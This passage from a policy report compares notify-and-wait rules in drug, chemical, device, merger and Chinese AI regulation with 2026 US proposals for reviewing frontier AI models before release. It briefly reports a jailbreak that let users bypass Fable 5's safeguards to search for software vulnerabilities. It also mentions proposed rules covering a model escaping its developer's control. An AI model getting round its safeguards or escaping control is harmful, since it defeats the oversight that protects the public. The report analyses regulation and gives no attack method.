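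The large providers filed first and launched afterwards, which suggests that registration was more than a matter of record. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, after the regulator had cleared a first group of services. Several competitors launched the same day. Earlier that month, Apple had removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese store, telling developers that such services needed a permit.

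The filing has also become more demanding. A technical standard issued in February 2024 calls for providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to get acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample before they file. Since April 2024, the regulator has told app operators to display the name and registration number of the model they use. It had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The rules have no provision for treating a service as registered if the regulator misses its deadline.

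For a major public chatbot, this is fairly good evidence that registration works as a permit. It is unclear how strict the permit is, because the regulator publishes the services it registers but not those it rejects or how long each review takes. Registration does much less to control downloads. The Measures apply to public services, and Chinese developers regularly publish model weights that people elsewhere can run without using any service in China.

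### What makes a waiting period drift?

At least five conditions could push a notify-and-wait rule towards requiring approval. The table compares them in the four cases above and in merger review, where the default outcome has lasted 50 years.

| Condition | Drugs | Chemicals | Devices | China's AI services | Mergers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authority can restart the clock alone | Yes | Yes, but it seldom did so before 2024 | Partly, by asking for more information | The clock gives no right to proceed | No |
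| Officials risk more blame for a bad release than for delay | Yes | Probably | Probably | Very likely | Less so |
| Customers or distributors demand a clearance | Little sign | Little sign | Likely | Yes | No |
| Companies face the same authority repeatedly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some do |
| A disaster changed the law | Yes, mostly abroad | No single one | No | No | No |

The power to restart the clock matters most when officials are blamed much more for releasing a harmful product than for delaying a harmless one. On the last day of the waiting period, an official will hold up a product that has a probability q of being harmful if q × b is greater than (1 − q) × d + c, where b is the blame for releasing a harmful product, d is the blame for delaying a harmless one, and c is the effort that a delay requires. Suppose b is 99 and d is 1. If a delay takes only a letter, c is close to zero,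 and the official will hold anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If it takes a lawsuit and c is 20, the threshold rises to 21%.

Kelsey's position was close to the first case. She could restart the waiting period with one letter, and President Kennedy gave her an award in 1962 for refusing to let the drug through. An official who released a useful drug on time would probably not receive a similar award. However, officials also face pressure to act quickly. Merrell campaigned hard for its application, and the chemical industry now publishes its own count of the EPA's missed deadlines. Companies know when a review has delayed them, but people never find out that a review saved them from a dangerous product.

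An approval requirement can also increase the blame for a bad release, because it gives opponents a decision to attack. In August 2026, two environmental groups sued the EPA over its approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). Such groups had less to challenge when the EPA could let a waiting period run out without making a finding. This may help explain why approval systems seldom turn back into waiting periods.

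The evidence that demand for a clearance letter helped turn waiting periods into approval systems is clearest in China, where app stores and the display rule make it difficult to operate without a registration number. During the 2025 government shutdown, Nasdaq was similarly cautious about companies that had dropped their delaying amendments. A hospital buying a new device has an obvious reason to ask for the FDA's letter, though by 1990 the law required it anyway. Customers do not seem to have played much part in the changes for drugs and chemicals.

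Repeated dealings with an authority only partly explain why waiting periods turned into approval systems. Companies had such dealings in all four systems that changed this way, but so do the investment firms and large companies that make one acquisition after another. Repeated dealings can also weaken the authority, as when Merrell tried to use its established contacts at the FDA to get around Kelsey. They probably make companies reluctant to proceed by default when a waiting period ends, but are not enough to turn the waiting period into an approval requirement.

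A disaster was decisive only in the shift to drug approval. The campaign that led to the 2016 chemicals law was mainly about weak controls on substances already in use, such as asbestos. A 2014 spill that cut off tap water for about 300,000 people in West Virginia added some pressure, but the chemical was not new. The reported White House request behind OpenAI's delayed rollout in 2026 suggests that informal approval doesn't require a change in the law.

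These cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and all except mergers were included because they changed. First drug trials are a useful check. Officials there also face severe blame for a death and deal with the same companies repeatedly, yet the 30-day default has survived. The FDA can impose a clinical hold so easily that reviewers with serious doubts don't need to keep restarting the waiting period. Under the 1938 law, a formal refusal required a hearing, and stalling was much easier. A legislature that makes it very hard to object may therefore encourage officials to delay by other means.

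### Why the default survived in merger review

The merger agencies cannot restart the clock on their own, and they have to win in court to block a deal, so c in the calculation above is high. Timing agreements weaken these safeguards, but only if the companies choose to sign them.

Letting the period expire is also less final for the merger agencies than it was for Kelsey, because they can challenge a deal after it closes without first finding new evidence. In 2021, the FTC began sending some companies letters warning that it was still investigating and that they would close at their own risk. The letters made the period's expiry less reassuring to those companies but did not extend the wait.

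Merger contracts reinforce the statute by commonly making closing conditional on the end of the waiting period. If the agency has said nothing by then, the buyer, the seller and their lenders can complete the deal without a letter of approval, and they don't have to persuade an outside body such as a stock exchange.

The number of merger filings is probably also a reason the default has survived. The EPA received 192 new-chemical notices in fiscal 2024 and can't decide most of its cases on time. The merger agencies receive about ten times as many filings, so if they had to approve every deal, they would need many more staff or would soon have a backlog.

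A bad merger rarely causes a scandal like thalidomide. It usually raises prices for many customers, who may never connect the increase to an FTC decision. Officials can therefore take more risk in letting a waiting period end without objecting, and they may still be able to break up the company later if they were wrong. If a published AI model caused a sudden and visible disaster, officials could be blamed, and they would have no way to withdraw the copies.

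## What do deadlines do to the quality of review?

A deadline can change what officials decide as well as when they decide it. The best evidence comes from the FDA's approval of new drugs, which follows clinical trials. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviewers, and in return the agency must finish nine out of ten reviews within a set time. If a review runs late, the company still cannot sell the drug, but the FDA risks losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

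### Drugs approved at the last minute

In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the FDA approved many drugs just before their deadlines, and that these drugs were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials challenged the findings in a letter to the journal, and the researchers published a correction. Carpenter returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), which examined 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008.

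The 1992 law gave the FDA six months to review priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement over existing treatments, and 12 months to review the rest. In 1997 the 12-month deadline became 10 months. For each month of a review, Carpenter and colleagues estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still waiting for a decision. For priority drugs, that chance was eight times as high in month six as in month four, and by month eight it had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. For other drugs, the peak moved when the deadline changed in 1997.

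| Month of review | Chance of approval under the 12-month deadline (baseline = 1) | Chance of approval under the 10-month deadline (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The shift from month 12 to month 10 is hard to explain without the deadline, although the second rise in month 13 makes the later pattern less clear.

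Carpenter and colleagues studied 337 drugs from the deadline era, comparing the safety records of those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved earlier or later. The odds that a drug later received a new black-box warning, the FDA's strongest safety label, were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. The odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. If companies withdrew 2% of the other drugs, that ratio would mean they withdrew about 12% of those approved just before a deadline. But withdrawals are rare, and the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 32 for the ratio.

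Reviewers might approve the easy drugs early and leave the doubtful ones until the deadline, in which case the deadline would not be causing the problems. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, and the company's experience. They also found a similar result when they compared drugs approved just before the deadline with drugs approved after a similar length of review before deadlines existed. These checks help, but they can't rule out differences the data don't record.

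If haste causes harm, it may be in the final steps of a review, when officials settle the drug's label and consult outside experts. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors reported a rush to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee. A hurried reviewer may therefore approve a drug that deserves approval, but at the wrong dose or without a warning that doctors need.

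In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis omitted obvious confounding factors. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA's 2008 letter. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, then used the FDA's internal records on 219 drugs, of which 30 later received black-box warnings and 11 left the market for safety reasons. The length of the review predicted neither outcome. The FDA has an interest in this result, though it also has the best records of its reviews.

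In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. They found that safety events were 1.9 times as frequent among near-deadline approvals (95% interval 1.19 to 3.05). They counted FDA safety communications as well as new warnings and withdrawals, which may explain why they found a link when the FDA's researchers did not. Only three of their 123 events were withdrawals, too few to really test the sevenfold estimate from 2012. Products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events, so fast review was not in itself linked to more of them.

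Officials also rush when no law requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that December accounted for 15% of American drug approvals and 21% of those in a group of European and Asian countries, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly across the year. They knew of no agency with a formal year-end quota, and suggest that officials were trying to finish pending work before the year ended. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than others for the same disease and year, although the American estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Drugs that companies had submitted in time for a December deadline were no riskier, which counts against the idea that companies save their worst applications for a busy month.

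On this evidence, deadlines clearly bunch decisions together. They probably also make some decisions worse, but the effect on later warnings is more likely to be near Downing's figure of 1.9 than near the much larger 2012 figures.

These studies concern approvals, which an official has to sign. Cohen and colleagues suggest that rushed officials lean towards approval because it counts as visible output and pleases companies and patients, while any harm may take years to appear. Under a notify-and-wait rule, an official who runs out of time can let a harmful product through by doing nothing. Time pressure can also push officials to object if objecting is easy, as with clinical holds.

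### Europe's merger clock

The European Commission reviews large mergers under stricter deadlines than the American agencies do. It has 25 working days to clear a merger or open an in-depth investigation, according to Better Regulation's *Article 10 Time limits for initiating proceedings and for decisions* (2004). The limit rises to 35 working days if the companies offer concessions or a member state asks to take over the case. An in-depth investigation lasts another 90 working days, with extensions in some cases. Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria (2026), in *Merger Control 2026*, put the share of deals that reach this stage at 3%.

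*Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (Council of the European Union, 2004) treats a merger as cleared if the Commission misses either deadline. The Commission can block a merger without a court order, but it can't keep the companies waiting by letting the deadline pass.

The Commission has two ways to get more time without breaking these limits. The 25 days begin only after it has received complete information, and it can stop the clock later if a company fails to supply information it formally demanded. When it investigated the Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri's plan to buy Chantiers de l'Atlantique, it stopped the clock for 216 working days, more than twice the basic length of an in-depth review. The companies abandoned the deal 49.7 months after announcing it, according to Dechert (2021), which calls the case an outlier. But stopping the clock is not unusual in hard cases, and the Commission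 did so in both of the in-depth investigations it finished in 2025.

### Delay before the filing

Much of the delay in Europe comes before the clock starts. Companies and officials first hold informal talks, known as pre-notification, about a draft filing. Because the first-stage deadline is the same for simple and complicated mergers, the Commission tends to move part of its review into these talks, according to Chambers' guide, *Merger Control 2026* (2026). Companies have good reason to cooperate, since a filing the Commission considers incomplete does not start the clock.

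Dechert's data for 2025 show how much time this can take.

| Cases concluded in 2025 | Number | Average time before filing | Average total time from announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared at the first stage with concessions | 9 | 10 months | 11.9 months |
| In-depth investigations | 2 | 8.4 months | 15.5 months |

In the first group, about 84% of the time passed before the companies filed, and the formal review could last at most 35 working days, or about seven weeks. Dechert starts counting when the companies announce the deal, so its figures include time spent preparing documents or waiting for other reasons. The talks themselves must have been shorter, by an unknown amount. These are also the difficult cases, whereas nearly 90% of the cases that the Commission concluded in 2025 went through a simplified procedure with more predictable timing.

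In the United States, most of the delay comes after a second request, yet significant investigations that ended in 2025 took an average of 12.3 months from announcement, about as long as the European cases. This suggests that the total delay depends more on the difficulty of a case and the need to negotiate concessions than on the length of the statutory time limit. A legislature that shortens the time limit without reducing the work may only move the delay to a stage that the law does not limit.

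In talks before filing, officials can tell a company which documents they need, which spares it from collecting the rest, and they can discover problems early, when they may be easier to fix. But the talks have no deadline after which the company can act without officials' consent, so officials can delay it indefinitely by asking for more drafts. Official statistics that begin with the filing leave out this delay and will make the authority look punctual.

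The United Kingdom's merger authority now aims to finish pre-notification talks within 40 working days, down from an average of 65, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The first-stage review that follows has a statutory limit of 40 working days, so the talks had on average lasted longer than the law allows for the review. Companies gain no right to proceed if the authority misses its new target, but they and legislators can check how long the talks take against it.

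### Who bears the cost of a slow authority?

If the European Commission misses its deadline, a merger goes ahead and consumers bear the risk that it will raise prices. If the FDA is late in approving a drug, the company loses sales and, if the drug is good, patients wait longer for it. In general, a slow review puts the public at risk when silence counts as clearance, but when silence counts as refusal it harms the applicant and anyone who would have benefited from the product.

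*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) points out that legal scholars had paid much more attention to appointments, budgets and procedures than to timing as a way of controlling agencies. One way legislators can control timing is to set a default outcome, which lets them decide in advance who will suffer if the agency is slow.

The choice also affects who will notice a slow authority. If silence means refusal, applicants can count the days and complain. But companies have no reason to complain about unread filings when silence clears them, and the public usually doesn't know, so an authority that has stopped reviewing properly could look efficient for years.

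Courts are also more useful to applicants than to people who fear a release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, people affected by delay can sue to make an agency take an action that the law requires, but not one that the law leaves to its discretion. The paper is about rulemaking, but the distinction also matters for individual cases. An authority normally has a duty to decide a licence application. Under a notify-and-wait rule, it may have no duty to decide anything, so someone who feared a release would have little to ask a court for before the deadline passed.

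*The Permit Power Revisited* (2014), by the legal scholars Eric Biber and J.B. Ruhl, discusses a way for agencies to make fewer individual decisions. Under a specific permit, an agency examines each case, while a general permit lets anyone who meets published conditions act with little or no individual review. This saves staff time and keeps a slow agency from holding up ordinary cases. But to write the conditions, the agency must know beforehand what makes an activity safe enough. An AI office might be able to write them for small updates to models it had already examined, but it would find this much harder for a model with new abilities.

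### Why staff and fees matter

Suppose an AI office has enough staff to examine four filings a month properly but receives ten. If developers need a licence before release, after a year the office will have decided 48 cases, and 72 developers will still be waiting. Under a 30-day notify-and-wait rule, it will have examined 48 filings, and up to 72 models will have been released without a proper review. The office would then have no backlog or missed deadlines to show that it was understaffed.

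The second result may be acceptable if the office can quickly pick out the filings that matter, as the merger agencies try to do when they investigate about one deal in ten. If it can't, it might divide its time equally and give each filing 40% of the attention it needs. A staff shortage that would delay decisions under a licensing rule, as in the EPA's chemicals backlog, leads to inadequate review under a notify-and-wait rule.

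Staffing for the average workload is not enough, because filings can arrive together. Cohen and colleagues found that in years when December's share of approvals was nine percentage points higher, each drug approved in December had about 10% more reported adverse effects in the United States. They suggest limiting approvals in any month to twice the average of the previous 11 months, or giving some drugs a second review after the rush. Under a notify-and-wait rule, companies choose when to file, so an authority cannot spread out its work this way unless it can extend some deadlines. It would need spare staff for busy months, or people it could borrow. Government inspectors found in 2003 that the FDA had trouble moving its own staff to where the work was.

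The 1992 drug law tried to match faster reviews with more money, raised through fees. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, but the fees cannot explain all of that growth because the count starts 11 years before they did. Without extra reviewers, the same deadlines would probably have led to more rushed reviews or more missed dates. Carpenter and colleagues note that cutting a slow agency's budget can make it slower, because it removes the people who could speed up the work.

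But the law also made the money depend on meeting deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues argue that an agency that misses them loses funds quickly and certainly, while a bad decision damages its reputation slowly, if at all. Officials therefore have reason to finish on time, even at the risk of a bad decision.

A notify-and-wait rule does not need that second pressure, because an authority that wants to stop a harmful release already has to act before the deadline. Legislators could therefore charge a fee large enough to pay for the review and let the authority keep it even if it needed an extension. OpenAI has proposed a deadline for government evaluations of AI models. Unless the evaluators have enough staff and computing power to meet it, the deadline will mainly determine how much they leave untested.

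## How far do current AI rules and proposals follow this model?

As of early December 2026, no US law requires an AI developer to notify the government and then wait before releasing a model. A voluntary federal scheme has a 30-day window, several state laws require reports but no delay, and the number of bills and company proposals is growing. Most of these measures include only some parts of a notify-and-wait rule. OpenAI, for instance, has proposed a deadline for government testing but no power to stop a release, while the main House bill of the summer would have created that power without requiring a wait beforehand.

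### The order of 2 June

The White House order concerns models that are good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of these abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet that standard. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

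Those 30 days come before a limited release, so the public could wait longer. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a memo from the law firm Skadden, read the order to mean that the government's early access would be followed by a narrow release to trusted partners instead of an immediate public launch. The order doesn't limit how long that narrow release may last.

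Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. President Trump was due to sign a version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) calls the final order a scaled-back version of that draft, but Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two nearly identical.

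The order sets no deadline for officials to tell a developer whether its model is covered or what they found when they examined it. Wilson Sonsini points out that a developer that disagrees with the NSA has little basis for challenging it, because the standard and the evidence are classified. The order also doesn't specify what happens if officials want more than 30 days. They could not legally require more time, since developers don't have to hand over their models at all.

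In practice, refusing may put a developer at a disadvantage. Levi and colleagues expect that developers who stay out could find it harder to get government contracts or early access to federal cybersecurity resources. The order also doesn't change the government's other powers, including export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Wilson Sonsini notes that a model the NSA has singled out for its hacking ability would be a strong candidate for such controls. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to a model already on the market.

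### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public. Trusted organisations continue to use Mythos, the version without Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to stop foreign nationals using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shuts off both for everyone |
| Late June | The government lets a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 |
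| 26 June | OpenAI gives a small group of partners a preview of GPT-5.6 and delays the wider launch at the government's request |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its restrictions on Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| July | After government testing, OpenAI announces the public launch of GPT-5.6 |

The June directive covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* recounts that Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens among its users, so the restriction led to a shutdown for all customers.

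Amazon had reportedly prompted the directive by discovering a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It let users search for software vulnerabilities with Fable 5, which the safeguards were supposed to prevent. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave attackers no more help than they could get from other public models. If so, attackers could still get equivalent help after the directive removed Fable 5. Outsiders could not easily check either side's view. A Cato Institute commentary (2026), written the day after the directive, complained that few facts were known and that the decision did not seem to follow a reasoned or open process.

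The directive also used export law in a new way. Export law normally covers transfers of technology, but the directive required Anthropic to get US approval before foreign nationals could merely use the models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). Just Security, a legal website, said it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. Some observers linked the choice to Anthropic's separate dispute with the Department of War, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February.

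To get the restrictions lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also said it had worked with the government on a system to detect and block jailbreaks.

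This sequence resembles a clinical hold on a drug trial already under way. The product was in use, officials suspended it with one message, and Anthropic then needed explicit approval to resume. But the FDA has published its grounds for a hold and must explain any hold in writing within 30 days, while Anthropic had no comparable list to consult beforehand. The directive also worked only because Anthropic hosted the models and could switch them off.

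The government asked OpenAI to delay the public launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to give access first to organisations that the government had approved. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" that should not become the normal way to release models.

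### Did OpenAI need permission?

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported, citing a source familiar with the situation, that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for the wider launch. A White House official rejected that description, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that testing was voluntary and that companies alone decided when to release their models.

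The official was right that no statute required OpenAI to wait. But the June order, which the official cited as proof that licensing had been ruled out, states only that its section on frontier models does not authorise a licensing requirement. That leaves open whether officials can create something similar with their existing powers. They had just done so for foreign users through the directive to Anthropic.

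OpenAI's conduct fits the definition of de facto approval, since it waited for a signal that the law did not require and said it would have preferred another process. It also made its decision two weeks after the Commerce Department had taken a rival's models off the market. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. OpenAI may have accepted outside testing partly or wholly because it saw real danger in a model with strong hacking and biology skills, but a company acting only out of caution would have had little reason to object publicly to the process.

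There was no binding waiting period in these events, so they don't show one turning into an approval system. But some of the conditions that pushed older regimes in that direction were present, in particular that officials risked very little by objecting and that the companies would soon return with another model. The events also suggest that developers can face delays even without a statutory clock. If officials had been bound by a 30-day clock and a duty to give reasons, OpenAI would at least have known when it could launch without an answer.

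Critics of regulation drew the opposite lesson. In comments reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer argued that unexplained orders would make companies hold back new models, which would deprive the public of useful tools. They object mainly to arbitrariness, so clear rules would answer part of their complaint. Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a standard process after their own delays, although each also has an interest in a process that binds its competitors.

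On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that the restrictions on Anthropic were a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. Asked whether the administration would set public rules for the whole industry, he replied, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

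### The framework nobody outside has seen

Three weeks later, on 4 August, the White House showed a framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, but did not publish it. Outsiders know about it from people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, a covered model is one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.

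During a review of up to 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employee access. If the reports are accurate, these employee limits are stricter than most proposals because they would restrict internal use, which a rule about public release normally does not cover. Officials from several parts of the government conduct the review, so no single office is responsible for finishing on time.

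The administration encouraged companies to submit models as close to their public form as possible. Officials then examine a nearly final product, including its safeguards, but a serious problem found that late is harder to fix without postponing the launch. Drug sponsors in the FDA's new pilot programme, by contrast, submit parts of their file early.

The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that some people thought the exclusion would help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. Some developers of open models, however, feared that customers would prefer closed models the government had examined. Similarly, demand for clearance letters has made some registration systems work like permits.

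The exclusion of open-weight models is odd for safety purposes, because a review before release is most useful when nobody can undo the release, and the framework reviews only models that their developers can still withdraw. The reason may be practical. The open-weight models that most worry Washington come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which would be unlikely to hand them to the NSA under a voluntary scheme. But the exclusion also covers American developers, who could join.

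People who otherwise disagree complained about the secrecy. Thierer called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter federal rules, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies it covers could not protect the public. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted a civilian agency in charge. Keeping the test classified may be justified, since publishing it could help developers train models to pass it and could show attackers what to look for. There seems to be less reason to keep the deadline, the definition of a covered model or the consequences of a late answer secret.

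### Reports without a wait

State laws are public and binding, but they don't delay releases. Under the California law described at the start, a developer has to publish safety information by the time it releases a model and can then proceed at once. New York has a similar law, and Illinois's legislature passed a third, SB 315. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says SB 315 differs from the other two by requiring independent audits. An audit may find that a company has ignored its own safety plan, but audits are scheduled by date, not by when a particular model launches.

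The European Union's AI Act is also binding and carries significant penalties. Developers who sign the accompanying code of practice report on a model's risks to the EU's AI Office around the time they put the model on the market, but the code gives the office no fixed period to object beforehand. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute tests models before release, but Levi and colleagues note that developers take part voluntarily.

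These laws could still support a waiting period, because they already define which developers must report and what the reports contain. A legislature could require the same report 30 days earlier. It would then have to decide what an official could do if they objected to the report, and the federal proposals differ widely on this.

### The proposals side by side

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) appeared on the same day as the June order, and Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) followed eight days later. On 23 July, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The table compares all four with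 the voluntary August framework on the six features of a notify-and-wait rule.

| Feature | August framework | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's leaked draft | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Planned release of a leading closed model | Public release of one of the most capable models | General release of a model that is more capable or less well protected than earlier ones | An imminent catastrophic risk | Deployment or substantial modification of a frontier model |
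| Filing | Access to the model | Access for a CAISI evaluation | Public report on the model, plus regular risk reports | Checks by registered private evaluators | Public report on the model |
| Start of the clock | When the developer hands over the model | Left to Congress | No waiting period | No waiting period | No waiting period |
| Extension | None reported | None | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
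| Default outcome | Release allowed | Release allowed | Release allowed | Release allowed | Release allowed |
| Who must go to court | Nobody, as the review is voluntary | Nobody, as CAISI cannot block a release | The agency, under one option | The Commerce Department | The developer |

All five allow release if the government does nothing. They differ in whether officials get time to look at a model before its release, and in what officials can do if they find a problem.

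### OpenAI's deadline without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint comes closest to a waiting period. Once CAISI has enough staff and expertise, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards and recommend changes within a time limit set by Congress. The developer would then make its own decision and publish its response alongside CAISI's findings. If CAISI ran out of time for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

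In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that this makes a "mandatory" evaluation closer to an advisory one. A developer could release a model that CAISI had warned against and face only bad publicity and later lawsuits. Those may be enough for moderate risks, but they are a weak answer to a catastrophe, since a court award would come after the damage. Khan also objects that the rule has least effect when CAISI is busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

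A capped extension would help with the workload problem without letting officials delay a release indefinitely. European merger rules treat difficult cases in roughly this way. The extension would not answer Khan's first objection. If CAISI can never block a release, ten more days would give it a better report to publish but still no way to act on the findings.

Two features make the blueprint stronger than it first appears. First, OpenAI proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that launched after a missed deadline might therefore be free to sell to the public but not to the government. Second, the blueprint leaves other federal powers in place. If CAISI reported that a model could help attack a power grid, the Commerce Department might issue another export directive before the launch. Together, the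 blueprint and the export powers would then work much like a notify-and-wait rule, although the power to object would rest on a contested reading of export law.

In its favour, the design keeps any one official from deciding alone whether the public may have a new technology, an aim Khan accepts as legitimate. It also takes account of CAISI's limits by introducing the duty only when the agency is ready. But as part of the package, OpenAI proposes that Congress override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if the override took effect first, there could be a period with neither state rules nor a federal evaluation.

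### Anthropic's framework and the leaked draft

Anthropic's June framework covers developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a report when they released a significantly more capable model, issue a broader risk report at least every six months, and hire an independent evaluator to review it.

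The framework then lists what a government agency could do if the reports are missing, the evaluator is unqualified or had too little access, or the evaluation finds a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency might fine the developer, bar it from releasing further models until it corrects the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic presented these as options that legislators could combine with limits on the agency, such as requiring it to go to court.

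One option that would be a useful addition to any waiting period is to let the agency impose a temporary remedy in cases of imminent catastrophic risk. The remedy would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it, so officials could act in time while a judge still had the final decision. By contrast, barring a developer's next model does nothing about the current one. That may be an adequate penalty for a company with a hosted service to protect, but it can't undo the harm done by a developer that has already published dangerous weights.

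The October draft proposed narrower powers. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

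Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, complained that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. That omission could influence the result in a close case, but it may matter less than it seems, because the department would have to prove a catastrophic risk to get an order at all.

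The evaluators caused more concern because they could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Anthropic's June framework had warned of "evaluator shopping" and suggested licensing evaluators, rating them and assigning the best at random in important cases. It had also said that Congress should not override state laws without a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's proposals. The draft would have overridden state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports without giving the Commerce Department power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models.

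A company spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Even Hashim said the draft had good provisions on security and the risks of automated AI research.

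According to Hashim, the company behind the draft wanted protection because the executive branch had targeted it. That is plausible, and the Fable 5 directive shows that the company had reason to worry. A court would probably have asked for better evidence than one disputed jailbreak before shutting down a product for 18 days.

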